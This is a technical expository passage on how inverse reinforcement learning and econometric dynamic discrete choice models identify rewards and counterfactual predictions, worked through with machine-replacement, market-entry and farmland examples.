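In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng wanted a machine to learn tasks whose reward is hard to write down, such as driving. They assumed that the expert's reward is a weighted sum θ·f(s,a) of known features f, with unknown weights θ. The expected total reward of a policy is then θ·μ, where μ contains the expected total of each feature. If a learner matches the expert's μ, it also matches the expert's expected total reward, whatever the weights are.

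In the good-or-worn example, the features can record whether the owner runs a good machine, runs a worn one or pays for a replacement. In the long run, the owner with taste shocks runs a good machine in 47 per cent of periods, runs a worn one in 24 per cent and pays for a replacement in 29 per cent. An apprentice who matches these frequencies earns the same average reward as the owner, excluding the shocks, whatever each activity is worth.

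Feature matching leaves a new ambiguity, because many policies can have the same feature totals. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolved it by choosing, from the probability distributions over paths that match those totals, the one with the greatest entropy. This distribution makes some paths more likely than others only as far as the features require. When transitions are deterministic, the probability of a path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

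"Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning" illustrates its model with three equally good routes, two of which share their first road. An earlier model applied the softmax to the value of the best continuation, so it gave the separate route a probability of one half and the other two a quarter each. Maximum entropy gives each route a third. Rust's model does too, because a driver who takes the shared road chooses again where it splits, and the taste shocks at that second choice add log 2 to the road's value.

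The weights θ are the multipliers on the matching constraints, so they depend on which features the researcher includes. Suppose an observer of the good-or-worn machine records only how often the owner replaces it. Among the policies with the same replacement total, the one with the most entropy replaces 29 per cent of machines whatever their condition. The corresponding reward is 0 for keeping and −0.91 for replacing, which differs from the owner's reward. An apprentice who follows this policy earns 0.55 per period, against the owner's 0.78. The guarantee does not rule out this gap, because it covers only rewards that the chosen features can express.

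Adding features removes this error but brings back the old ambiguity. With a separate feature for every state and action, maximum entropy still selects a single policy, but any potential can shift the weights without changing that policy. Maximum entropy determines the reward only if the features cannot reproduce such a shift. Rust's assumption about the shape of the running cost played a similar role.

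To test their method, Ziebart and colleagues fitted weights for 22 features, such as road types and turns, to GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On withheld trips, the predicted route matched on average 79 per cent of the distance the driver travelled, compared with 72 per cent for a prediction based on travel time. They assumed that the weights were the same for every destination, which let them pool the trips. Each destination created a slightly different environment, and such variation can help to identify a reward, but they did not use it for that purpose.

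The 2008 method handled random transitions only approximately. In 2010, Ziebart and colleagues showed that if a model treats future states as already known, the agent acts as if it could choose the outcome of chance by accepting a penalty. For example, if the owner keeps a good machine and the next state is equally likely to have a value of 13.54 or 11.89, such a model would value the future at log(½e^13.54 + ½e^11.89) = 13.0 instead of the correct average, 12.7. Maximum causal entropy removes this error by conditioning each action only on what the agent has seen so far.

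The 2010 paper says that utilities in its model should be interpreted as potentials for inferring the probabilities of decisions, and it does not present the resulting reward as the agent's true motive. It uses "potential" in the statistical sense, not the sense used in reward shaping. In a helicopter simulation, the method learned a controller from five flawed demonstrations of hovering, and the paper evaluated that controller by its cost under the original cost function. The method did not need to recover that function, because its quadratic features guaranteed that the controller would do at least as well as the demonstrations.

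*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) later generalized this reasoning: whether ambiguity in a reward matters depends on what the reward is used for.

Neither the 2008 paper nor the 2010 paper cites Rust, Hotz and Miller, or other work on structural estimation, although the 2010 paper mentions econometrics among the fields that use maximum entropy. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, does credit Rust with closely related policies and algorithms. It also notes that random shocks in an economist's model lead to the same softmax form, and calls for more exchange between the fields.

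## 2002 to 2021: economists ask which predictions are identified anyway

An economist who sets a scrap value to zero usually wants to predict the effect of a tax, a subsidy or a new regulation, and rarely cares about the scrap value. Economists call such a prediction a counterfactual. A wrong assumption about the scrap value does no harm if the counterfactual is still right. A counterfactual is identified if every reward that fits the observed choices gives the same prediction.

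### Predicting without the reward

Aguirregabiria's *Another Look at the Identification of Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2007) showed that a researcher can predict the effects of many policies without knowing the reward, or even the difference in reward between two actions. Its first draft dates from May 2002, two months after Magnac and Thesmar's article appeared.

The prediction depends on the distribution of the taste shocks and on a comparison of two plans. Under one plan, the decision maker takes the reference action J forever. Under the other, the decision maker takes action a once and J from then on. Leaving out the shocks, the second plan is better by

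r_a + βP_a(I − βP_J)^(-1) r_J − (I − βP_J)^(-1) r_J = r_a − A_a r_J = b_a.

This is the vector b_a from the matrix form, and a researcher can compute it without knowing any reward. For the new-or-old machine, it is 1.1 at either age under both the true rewards and the normalized ones (0 for replacing and 1.1 for keeping).

Aguirregabiria's method requires the researcher to know how much the policy changes the reward, in units of something observable such as earnings or output. This amount may vary with the state and the action in any way, but not with the taste shocks. He applied the method to hypothetical pension reforms, using data on male blue-collar workers in Sweden.

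Suppose the government pays the owner 1 for every replacement. Under the true rewards, replacing then earns −1 for a new machine and −2 for an old one. An old machine is still worth 1 less than a new one, so the advantage of keeping falls from 1.1 to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The owner replaces with probability 1/(1 + e^0.1) = 0.475 at either age. Under the normalized rewards, replacing earns 1 and keeping earns 1.1, which gives the same probability of 0.475.

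Now suppose that the policy halves the replacement cost instead. The true rewards for replacing become −1 and −1.5, and solving the soft Bellman equation gives replacement probabilities of 0.42 for a new machine and 0.55 for an old one. Under the normalized rewards, half of nothing is nothing, so the predicted probability stays at 0.25. Other assumptions about the replacement reward, all of which fit the original behaviour perfectly, give other answers:

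| Assumed reward for replacing (new, old) | Replacement probability after a subsidy of 1 | Replacement probability after halving the cost (new, old) |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −3 (true) | 0.475 | 0.42, 0.55 |
| 0, 0 | 0.475 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| −1.1, −1.1 (Rust's restrictions) | 0.475 | 0.37, 0.37 |
| −3, −2 | 0.475 | 0.66, 0.54 |

The two policies differ in what the researcher has to know. Halving the cost saves the owner 1 on a new machine and 1.5 on an old one. A researcher who knew those two amounts could add them to the normalized rewards and correctly predict 0.42 and 0.55, but one who knows only that the cost falls by half needs the cost itself to calculate the savings.

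Rust's policy experiment has this weakness. He varied the replacement cost to trace out Zurcher's demand for new engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost may depend on mileage, this demand curve is not identified for percentage changes in the cost, such as those a rise in mechanics' wages would cause. Rust's curve therefore relies on his assumption that replacement costs the same at every mileage.

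### Entry, exit and the price of land

The problem matters most in studies of competition, where economists routinely simulate the effect of lower entry costs. *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (Aguirregabiria and Suzuki, 2013) examines firms that pay a cost to enter a market, pay a fixed cost while they operate and receive a scrap value when they leave. Data on entry and exit identify only two functions, too few to separate these three. Most of the applications the paper lists set the scrap value to zero, and others set the fixed cost to zero.

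Aguirregabiria and Suzuki found that these conventions affect the predicted response to a change in the process that generates future prices, but not to a change of known size in any of the three components. In one of their examples, a hotel chain buys land when it enters a town, pays property tax while it operates and sells the land when it leaves. If land prices start to behave differently, the chain's response depends on how each of the three components varies with the price of land, which the data do not identify. In their numerical examples, the usual conventions produced errors large enough to reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

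Andriy Norets and Xun Tang reached the same two conclusions in 2014, for known additive changes and for changed transitions. They also showed that predictions are still identified when a policy multiplies every reward by the same number. These results covered particular policies in models with two actions. In 2021, Kalouptsidi and colleagues provided a general test for whether a prediction is identified.

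### The criterion

Take two actions, a and J, and let a tilde mark quantities after the policy. The policy changes the rewards to

r̃_a = H_a r_a + g_a and r̃_J = H_J r_J + g_J.

The researcher specifies the matrices H and the vectors g. A subsidy of known size goes into g, and a percentage change goes into H. The policy may also change the transitions from A_a to Ã_a.

Behaviour after the policy obeys the same relation as behaviour before it, r̃_a = Ã_a r̃_J + b̃_a, where b̃_a now depends on the new choice probabilities. Inserting the new rewards and replacing r_a with A_a r_J + b_a gives

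b̃_a = (H_a A_a − Ã_a H_J) r_J + H_a b_a + g_a − Ã_a g_J.

The only unknown on the right is r_J. Each value of b̃_a goes with exactly one set of choice probabilities, those of a decision maker who earns b̃_a from action a and nothing from J. The prediction is therefore identified if and only if it does not depend on r_J, which requires

H_a A_a = Ã_a H_J.

For the subsidy, both H matrices are the identity and the transitions do not change, so the condition holds. The formula then gives b̃_keep = 1.1 − 1 = 0.1, as before. For the halved cost, H_keep is the identity and H_replace is half the identity, so the condition fails because it would require A_keep to equal half of itself.

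When there are more actions and each action's new reward depends only on its own old reward, the same condition must hold for every action other than J. If the policy changes rewards nonlinearly, derivatives replace the H matrices, and the condition must hold at every reward that fits the data. Few nonlinear policies satisfy it.

A researcher can check the condition before estimating any reward, because it involves only the transitions, the discount factor and the policy. It does not involve the vectors g or the distribution of the taste shocks. A policy that changes that distribution in a known way does not prevent identification.

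### Which policies pass

Additive changes of known size always pass. Multiplying every reward by the same number λ also passes, because λA_a = A_a λ. If every reward for the machine doubles while the taste shocks stay the same, the advantage of keeping the machine doubles to 2.2 and the owner replaces 10 per cent of machines, whichever reward the researcher started from. Adding one constant to every reward passes too, but it has no effect on choices. Kalouptsidi and colleagues proved that, among linear changes to the reward, only these three and their combinations pass in every environment. The researcher has to check any other change against the transitions in the data.

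The effect of removing an action is identified as long as the remaining actions keep their rewards and transitions. For example, suppose the owner can also sign a contract under which a dealer replaces the machine with probability one half, and earns the average of the rewards for keeping and replacing by signing it. At either age, the owner keeps the machine 52 per cent of the time, signs the contract 30 per cent of the time and replaces the machine 17 per cent of the time. From this behaviour, an observer can correctly predict that without the contract the owner would replace the machine 25 per cent of the time. Economists have used predictions of this kind to study the effects of removing social security, a welfare programme, and access to medical care in the first days of an illness.

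Predicting the effect of a new action is harder. Prediction is possible for the contract because the contract's reward and transitions are both averages of those for keeping and replacing. Past choices do not contain the information needed to predict the effect of an action unlike the existing ones.

Predictions about proportional changes in rewards are nearly always unidentified. The policy must multiply the rewards of all actions in a state by the same factor, and a subsidy that cuts only the entry cost by some percentage does not. Published studies have simulated such cuts for exporters, supermarkets, nursing homes and makers of hard drives. Even if the factor is the same for all actions, the prediction is usually unidentified when the factor differs between states. For the machine, a prediction with such a factor would be identified only if the off-diagonal entries of A_keep were zero,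 and they are −0.9 and 0.9.

Another common experiment gives one group the rewards of another. Economists have asked how dentists in areas short of health professionals would behave if they faced the entry costs of other areas, and how minority women's careers would look if they had white women's preferences and opportunities. If the swap covers only some of the actions, the prediction is not identified. For example, suppose two machine owners have different replacement costs, and a researcher gives the first owner the second one's costs. If the researcher has set both owners' replacement rewards to zero, the swap replaces zero with zero and appears to have no effect. If the swap covers all actions, the prediction is identified only when A_a is the same for both groups, as it is when their transitions are the same.

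### Changed transitions

When only the transitions change, the condition reduces to Ã_a = A_a. A policy that affects the transitions of only one action in a two-action model cannot satisfy it. The maintenance improvement considered earlier, under which half of the new machines that are kept stay new, changes the first row of A_keep from (1.9, −0.9) to (1.45, −0.45). This is why rewards that fitted the original behaviour equally well predicted different effects of the improvement. The same condition applies to a change in the discount factor.

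Arcidiacono and Miller studied short panels, in which the data end before the decision maker's horizon does and rewards or transitions may change over time. They showed that the decision maker's response to a temporary change in rewards is identified even though the rewards are not. Once the change ends, each state has the same value as it would have had without the change, so the researcher does not need to know what happens after the data end.

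They found an exception for changed transitions that relies on single-action finite dependence, which holds when repeating one particular action eventually erases the effect of today's choice. Replacement has this property because an owner who replaces the machine next period will have a new one afterwards, whatever the owner does today. If the researcher also knows the reward for replacing, the response to new transitions is identified. The researcher therefore needs evidence on replacement costs before predicting the effect of better maintenance.

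In a static model, A_a is always the identity matrix, so predictions about changed transitions and removed actions are identified. Predictions about proportional changes to a single action's reward are still not identified, because they depend on the level of the reward and static choices identify only differences between rewards.

### Why welfare needs more

A government that subsidizes replacement may also want to know how much better off owners are. The gain in a state is Ṽ − V, the value after the policy minus the value before. The formula for V in terms of the reference action gives

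Ṽ − V = (I − βP̃_J)^(-1)(H_J r_J + g_J − log π̃_J) − (I − βP_J)^(-1)(r_J − log π_J).

Even if the new choice probabilities are identified, r_J remains in this expression unless

H_J = (I − βP̃_J)(I − βP_J)^(-1).

The condition holds if the policy does not change the rewards or transitions of action J. It also holds for an additive change of known size, where H_J and the right-hand side are both the identity. The replacement subsidy raises the value of a new machine by 3.57 under both the true and the normalized rewards.

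Rescaling the rewards by a common factor meets the condition for behaviour but not the one for welfare. Doubling every reward for the machine cuts replacement from 25 to 10 per cent under either the true or the normalized rewards. The true rewards are costs, so doubling them lowers the value of a new machine by 10.8, but the normalized rewards are never negative, so doubling them raises it by 9.2. A researcher who used the normalized rewards would therefore predict the owner's behaviour exactly but mistake a large loss for a gain.

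### What a correct functional form adds

Many published studies change the transitions anyway, for example by making demand more volatile. Kalouptsidi and colleagues found that most of these predictions are identified after all, because the studies assume more about the reward than that it is some function of state and action. A common specification is

r(a,k,w) = θ₀(a,k) + θ₁(a,k) Z(a,w).

Here k is a state that the decision maker controls, such as the age of a machine, and w is one they cannot influence, such as the price of the machine's output. Z is something the researcher can measure, such as revenue. If w takes at least three values and shifts expected revenue enough, the slopes θ₁ are identified, but the intercepts θ₀ are not, and one number for each value of k remains free.

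The unknown numbers therefore concern only k. A policy that changes how w evolves does not alter the path of k under any fixed plan, such as replacing every period. It changes the value of such plans only through future revenue, which the researcher can calculate. Both behaviour and welfare are then identified.

This argument depends on the specification being correct. It would fail if the cost of replacing a machine also varied with the price of its output in a way the researcher did not know. This problem arises in Aguirregabiria and Suzuki's hotel chain example, where the price of land directly affects both the entry cost and the scrap value.

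### A simulated market

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested these results on a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market with high, medium or low demand. The discount factor is 0.95. Entry costs 9, an incumbent that stays active pays a fixed cost of 5.5 per period, and a firm that leaves receives 10. They solved for the firm's choice probabilities, treated them as data and recovered the costs under two different conventions.

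| | True value | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |

All three columns produce the same behaviour. In each, the entry cost minus 0.95 times the scrap value is −0.5, and the fixed cost plus 0.05 times the scrap value is 6. The first quantity is what a firm loses if it enters now and leaves next period, apart from the shocks. The second is the fixed cost plus the interest a firm gives up by delaying its exit one period.

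They then ran four experiments. The table shows the probability that an inactive firm enters when demand is low, which was initially 73.0 per cent.

| Experiment | True rewards | Scrap value set to zero | Fixed cost set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Entry cost cut by 10 per cent | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |
| All demand levels equally likely each period | 87.0% | 87.0% | 87.0% |
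| Entry cost taken from a more profitable market | 91.4% | 81.7% | 100.0% |

The first two policies are the same in reality, since 10 per cent of 9 is 0.9. Setting the scrap value to zero, however, makes the estimated entry cost negative, so a 10 per cent cut acts as a small tax and entry falls. Setting the fixed cost to zero makes the same cut worth 11.35, and the firm enters and leaves repeatedly to collect it. For an inactive firm facing low demand, the true gain in value is 5.5, but the estimated gain is −0.3 under the first convention and 89.8 under the second.

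The third experiment changes only the demand process, and variable profits are known, so all the predictions agree. In the fourth, the true entry cost falls by 3, from 9 to 6. Setting the scrap value to zero makes it appear to fall by 1.1, and setting the fixed cost to zero makes it appear to fall by 50.5. The first of these predictions has the right sign, but a researcher could not tell from the choice data that it is too small.

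### Farmland in the United States

Their second application used real data on whether field owners plant crops each year or use the land in some other way, such as pasture or hay. The reward has the form described above, with crop returns as Z and the number of years since the field was last in crops as the controlled state. The data cover 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and 132 of these from 2008. Owners kept about 85 per cent of cropped fields in crops the next year. They replanted 27 to 43 per cent of fields after one year without crops, depending on the year, but only 1.6 per cent after two.

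An earlier study by Paul Scott, one of the three economists, had set the intercepts for not planting to zero. To test that restriction, Kalouptsidi and colleagues added data on the sale prices of fields. If a field sells for what it is worth to its owner, V can be inferred from the price, and the matrix form then gives every reward without a reference action. The table gives the average estimated intercepts in dollars per acre.

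| Decision and history of the field | Zero restrictions | Resale prices |
|---|---|---|
| Plant, after crops last year | −722 | −1,229 |
| Plant, after one year without crops | −2,584 | −1,119 |
| Plant, after two or more years without crops | −5,071 | −4,530 |
| Do not plant, after crops last year | 0 | −2,380 |
| Do not plant, after one year without crops | 0 | 470 |
| Do not plant, after two or more years without crops | 0 | −455 |

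The test rejected the hypothesis that the last three intercepts are all zero. The restriction also distorts the estimated cost of planting. Owners plant less often after a year without crops than after a year with them. If the intercept for leaving land unplanted is always the same, the model can explain this only by making planting much more expensive after a break, which is implausible because farmers often rest land for a year to restore the soil. When the model uses resale prices, planting is slightly cheaper after a year's rest.

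Kalouptsidi and colleagues then used each set of estimates to make two predictions. One was the long-run elasticity of cropland, which measures how much the planted area eventually grows if crop returns rise permanently by 10 per cent. Such a rise changes only the identified part of the reward, and both sets of estimates give an elasticity of 0.57.

The other prediction was the effect of a fertilizer tax. Rested land needs less fertilizer, so they modelled the tax as an added cost of planting two years in a row, equal to a tenth of the estimated benefit of resting the land for a year. This changes the intercepts in proportion to their unknown values, so by the criterion the response is not identified. With resale prices, the tax reduces cropland by 16 per cent in the long run. Under the zero restrictions, resting the land appears to be harmful, so the tax acts as a subsidy and cropland grows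 by 32 per cent.

The resale estimates depend on their own assumption that the market has many similar buyers and sellers and that prices equal the owners' valuations. They are also imprecise. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cost of planting after a year's rest runs from $284 to $4,020 per acre, so the data provide only weak evidence that resting the land makes planting cheaper. The elasticity of 0.57 depends on neither the zero restrictions nor the resale prices.

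## 2021: the reference action and the potential turn out to be the same freedom

While economists worked out which predictions do not depend on the reference action, machine learning researchers had no exact account of which rewards fit a given policy. Ng and colleagues had described the reward changes that preserve the optimal policy in every environment, and Ng and Russell had described the rewards that fit a strictly optimal agent, a set too large to be of much use. In 2021, Cao and colleagues gave an exact account for agents who follow the softmax rule. Their theorem uses the same equation that Kalouptsidi and colleagues used in economics that year, r_a = log π_a + (I − βP_a)V. It implies that an economist who fixes the reward of a reference action is choosing a potential.

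### One reward for every value function

Take a policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any function v of the state. Cao and colleagues proved that exactly one reward has π as its optimal policy and v as its value function:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − β Σ_s′ P_a(s′|s) v(s′).

Here λ is the weight on the entropy bonus or, equivalently, the scale of the taste shocks. It equals 1 in what follows.

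No other reward can fit π, because the matrix form showed that every reward that fits π satisfies this formula with its own value function in place of v.

It remains to check that this reward does produce v. Let V be the value function it produces, and let g = V − v. Inserting the reward into the soft Bellman equation gives

exp g(s) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp(β Σ_s′ P_a(s′|s) g(s′)).

The right-hand side is an average of exponentials, and each exponent is β times an average of g. In the state where g is largest, max g ≤ β max g, so max g is zero or negative. In the state where g is smallest, min g ≥ β min g, so min g is zero or positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere, V equals v, and the softmax rule returns π.

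The policy thus places no restriction on the value function. For the new-or-old machine, suppose someone claims that a new machine is worth 0 and an old one 5. The formula then gives rewards of −4.79 for keeping a new machine, 0.21 for keeping an old one, −1.39 for replacing a new one, and 3.61 for replacing an old one. An owner with these rewards prefers old machines but still replaces a quarter of them, exactly as the true owner does.

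### The same result in 2002

Magnac and Thesmar's Proposition 2 has the same structure, except that it fixes the reference action's reward today and its value next period instead of a value function. With Gumbel shocks, fixing those two quantities determines the value function, and vice versa.

To see this in the two-period setting, write V₁ and V₂ for the values of a state today and next period, and Q₂ for the choice-specific value next period. The softmax rule for the reference action J gives

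V₂ = Q₂(·,J) − log π₂(J|·) and V₁ = r_J + βP_J V₂ − log π₁(J|·).

The two functions that Magnac and Thesmar fixed, r_J and Q₂(·,J), therefore determine V₁ and V₂, and vice versa. In both papers, the reward of any other action is log π₁(a|·) + V₁ − βP_aV₂. Cao and colleagues give this as the finite-horizon version of their theorem.

In a stationary problem with an infinite horizon, V₁ and V₂ are the same function, so one function is free instead of two. Unlike Magnac and Thesmar, Cao and colleagues hold the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed. But their theorem applies at every discount factor, so it too implies that one cannot infer how patient the decision maker is from choices in one environment.

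### The dictionary

Suppose that two rewards, r and r′, produce the same policy, with values V and V′. Both satisfy the formula, and log π is the same in each. Subtracting one from the other gives, for every action a,

r′_a − r_a = (I − βP_a)(V′ − V).

If two rewards fit the same behaviour, they differ by (I − βP_a)Φ for every action a, where the potential Φ = V′ − V is the same for all actions. Conversely, adding (I − βP_a)Φ to the reward of every action only replaces v with v + Φ in the formula, so the policy stays the same.

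The equation holds for the reference action too. Setting a = J and solving for the potential gives

Φ = (I − βP_J)^(-1)(r′_J − r_J).

The inverse exists, so each assumption about the reference action's reward corresponds to exactly one potential, and each potential to one assumption.

| Choice in econometrics | Equivalent in machine learning |
|---|---|
| Fix the reference action's reward at r_J | Choose the value function v = (I − βP_J)^(-1)(r_J − log π_J) |
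| Change that reward from r_J to r′_J | Add the potential (I − βP_J)^(-1)(r′_J − r_J) |
| Add a constant c to r_J | Add the potential c/(1 − β) in every state |
| Set r_J equal to log π_J | Use the logarithm of the policy as the reward |

For the new-or-old machine, replacing truly earns −2 and −3. Setting both rewards to zero raises them by 2 and 3. Using the inverse matrix computed earlier, the potential is

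- new: 10 × 2 + 0 × 3 = 20
- old: 9 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 21

This potential raises the reward for keeping a new machine by 20 − 0.9 × 21 = 1.1 and the reward for keeping an old one by 0.1 × 21 = 2.1, so the true rewards of 0 and −1 both become 1.1, as under the zero normalization. The values rise from −6.13 and −7.13 to 13.87 at both ages.

The potential (0, 1), which earlier made the rewards the same at both ages, differs from (20, 21) by a constant of 20. This constant only adds 0.1 × 20 = 2 to every reward. Apart from that shift, the economist's zero normalization and the engineer's shaping bonus change the reward in the same way.

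In practice, an engineer who adds a shaping bonus knows Φ, but an economist who sets r_J to zero does not, because Φ then depends on the true r_J.

### The shaping subspace

The set of changes that a potential can make to the reward depends on the transitions and the discount factor, but not on the choices. In *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) treat this set as a linear subspace of the space of rewards, the shaping subspace U(P). The rewards that fit a policy π are log π plus any element of U(P).

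For the new-or-old machine, a reward is a list of four numbers, and U(P) consists of all combinations of two lists:

| Potential (new, old) | Keep new | Keep old | Replace new | Replace old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.9 |
| (0, 1) | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

In general, U(P) has one dimension per state, because (I − βP_a)Φ is zero only if Φ is zero. This confirms the earlier count of unknowns. One dimension contains the constant shifts, which are harmless. The other |S| − 1 change how rewards compare across states or actions.

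### The logarithm of the policy

Setting v = 0 in Cao and colleagues' formula gives the reward log π. With β = 0, the formula reduces to r = log π + v, so inserting the true values V gives the choice-specific values Q(s,a). These are the one-period rewards of the static model in Manski's equivalence. Manski's rewards and log π therefore differ only by V(s), which never affects choices in a static model because it depends only on the state.

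Manski's construction makes the future irrelevant by setting the discount factor to zero. The log-policy reward makes it irrelevant at any discount factor, because it gives every state the same value. Both therefore predict that behavior will not change when the transitions do.

Cao and colleagues argue that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, because they set the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its one-period reward. This description is too broad for the maximum entropy approach. In the 2008 example with three equally good routes, the model assigns probability two thirds to the road that two of them share, whereas a myopic driver would ignore how many routes continue from it.

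### Other ways to pick one reward

Fixing the reward of one action is only one way to choose an element of this set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) and van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, fix an average reward in each state:

Σ_a ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s).

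The researcher supplies the reference policy ν and the function g. If ν always takes action J, the condition fixes the reward of J. If ν gives all actions equal weight and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The researcher can also fix the total value of following ν forever at h by setting g = h − βP_νh, where P_ν is the average of the transition matrices with weights ν.

The proof that this identifies the reward repeats the earlier derivation with averages. Let m(s) be the average of log π(a|s) under ν. Averaging the reward formula over actions gives g = m + (I − βP_ν)V, so

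V = (I − βP_ν)^(-1)(g − m).

Van der Laan and colleagues compute the reward in a way that suits large problems. They treat log π − g as the reward and evaluate the policy ν under it. The normalized reward of action a is then g plus the gain from taking a once and then following ν, compared with following ν from the start. With a single reference action and g = 0, this gain is the vector b_a from the matrix form.

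The table compares several conditions for the new-or-old machine.

| Condition | Potential (new, old) | Keep (new, old) | Replace (new, old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | −2, −3 |
| Replacing earns 0 | 20, 21 | 1.1, 1.1 | 0, 0 |
| Keeping earns 0 | 9, 10 | 0, 0 | −1.1, −1.1 |
| Rewards sum to 0 | 14.5, 15.5 | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.55, −0.55 |
| Reward is log π | 6.13, 7.13 | −0.29, −0.29 | −1.39, −1.39 |

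The last four rows differ only by a constant, and none of them shows the cost of ageing, because each convention treats the two ages alike. A researcher who tried all four and found the same pattern each time might wrongly conclude that the result was robust.

Supplying a correct g recovers the true reward exactly. For the machine, that g is the true average of the two rewards, which is −1 for a new machine and −2 for an old one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests estimating g from separate data on outcomes, such as historical results under standard medical care. The reference policy can also be the observed policy. The average earnings of new and old machines would then be enough, without a record of which ones the owner replaced, provided the figures exclude the taste shocks and are in the same units as the rewards. In an experiment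 with 20 actions, the rewards recovered with a separate sample of states and outcomes were more accurate than those from methods that used only a reference action and behaviour.

### Other distributions of the taste shocks

Cao and colleagues' theorem is about entropy, and so about Gumbel shocks. Magnac and Thesmar's proposition allows any known distribution. Under a different distribution, V(s) − Q(s,a) is no longer −log π(a|s), but it is still some known function of the choice probabilities in state s. Call it ψ_a. The reward formula becomes

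r_a = −ψ_a + (I − βP_a)V.

When two rewards fit the same choices, ψ_a cancels from their difference. The shaping subspace is therefore the same for every shock distribution, and only the starting point changes. With normal shocks of the same variance, the zero normalization gives 1.22 for keeping the machine instead of 1.1, but the same potentials still lead from there to the other rewards.

Mai and Jaillet showed that each shock distribution corresponds to a bonus on the choice probabilities, so the 2002 proposition already covered many of the alternatives to entropy that machine learning researchers later considered.

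The argument requires the decision maker to take every action with positive probability. Suppose the difference between two shocks can never exceed 2 and keeping the machine is better by 3. Then the owner never replaces it, and an observer learns only that the advantage of keeping is at least 2. Gumbel and normal shocks avoid this problem because they have no upper or lower limit.

### When shaping is not the whole story

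Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour worked out what happens in general. They replaced entropy with any convex penalty f on the agent's behaviour and allowed safety constraints, such as a limit on how often the agent may take a risky action. They described behaviour by μ(s,a), the discounted share of time that the agent spends taking action a in state s. In this notation, the rewards for which the observed behaviour is optimal are

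r ∈ ∂f(μ) + U(P) + C(μ) + E(μ).

The first term is the gradient of the penalty (or the set of its subgradients where it has a kink). For entropy, it is log π up to an element of U(P). The set C(μ) contains the costs of all binding safety constraints, multiplied by any non-negative numbers. E(μ) contains all reductions in the rewards of actions that the agent never takes. If C and E contain only zero and f has a single gradient at μ, shaping is the only freedom.

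Their examples have a single state and two actions, which earn rewards of 0 and 2. With only one state, a potential can only add the same constant to both rewards, so an observer should be able to learn the gap of 2 between them.

| Setting | Share of each action | What the observer learns about the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 12%, 88% | exactly 2 |
| Penalty of half the sum of squared shares | 0%, 100% | at least 1 |
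| Entropy, second action limited to 75% | 25%, 75% | at least 1.10 |

With the squared penalty, the agent never takes the first action, so that action's reward could be much lower without changing the agent's behaviour. Entropy rules this out because the marginal benefit of raising an action's probability becomes infinite as that probability approaches zero. Many other penalties lack this property, including sparse Tsallis entropy, which some researchers use because it lets an agent give poor actions zero probability.

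In the last row, the limit stops the agent from taking the second action as often as it otherwise would, so a higher reward for that action would not change its behaviour. If the observer does not know about the limit, the softmax rule gives an incorrect gap of log 3 = 1.10.

The same mistake can occur with the new-or-old machine. Suppose the owner would choose to replace the machine in 25 per cent of periods, but a supplier limits replacement to 20 per cent. An observer unaware of the limit would infer an advantage of log 4 = 1.39 for keeping, instead of log 3 = 1.10. If the supplier then lifted the limit, the observer would wrongly expect the owner to keep replacing the machine in 20 per cent of periods.

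With no penalty or constraints, the formula reduces to Ng and Russell's setting. The observed actions have rewards (I − βP_a)Φ, and unused actions can have any reward up to that level. Ng and Russell's inequalities and Cao and colleagues' theorem are therefore two cases of one result. They differ because E(μ) contains only zero when every action has a positive probability.

### Finite horizons and continuous states

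If the problem ends on a known date and rewards may change over time, each date has its own free potential. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) proved this in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for a very general class of state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The rewards that produce the same behaviour differ by potentials and by changes at points that the agent reaches with probability zero. For example, if mileage is continuous, a bus has zero probability of being at exactly 100,000 miles when the manager decides, so the reward there is arbitrary. Likewise, an owner who starts with a new machine reveals nothing about the first-period reward from an old one.

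A finite horizon can also help identify a reward that does not change over time. Cao and colleagues extended a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues, which covered deterministic transitions. They showed that such a reward is identified up to a constant if the terminal reward is known, the agent can reach every state by a common date, and different sequences of actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits to the states.

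The new-or-old machine satisfies these conditions with two decisions. Suppose the machine is worthless after the second. At that point the advantage of keeping it is the static difference of 2 at either age, so the owner replaces 12 per cent of machines. One period earlier, the owner replaces 25 per cent, which implies an advantage of 1.1. If the rewards are the same on both dates, the drop of 0.9 must come from the machine's future value. An old machine must therefore be worth 1 less than a new one at the second decision. This difference is the cost of ageing, which can't be recovered from the stationary problem.

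A terminal date alone was not enough for identification in Magnac and Thesmar's analysis. The result here also assumes that rewards stay constant. Cao and colleagues note that the data must also contain many short histories, whereas one long history is enough in the stationary case.

### Is fixing the reference action harmless?

This freedom does not worsen the model's fit, but a fit guaranteed in advance is not evidence for the model. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that some reward fits any policy with positive probabilities, even if the decision maker does not behave as the model assumes. For example, an owner who replaces the machine whenever two coins both land heads would appear to have the same rewards as one who weighs the costs and replaces it with the same probability.

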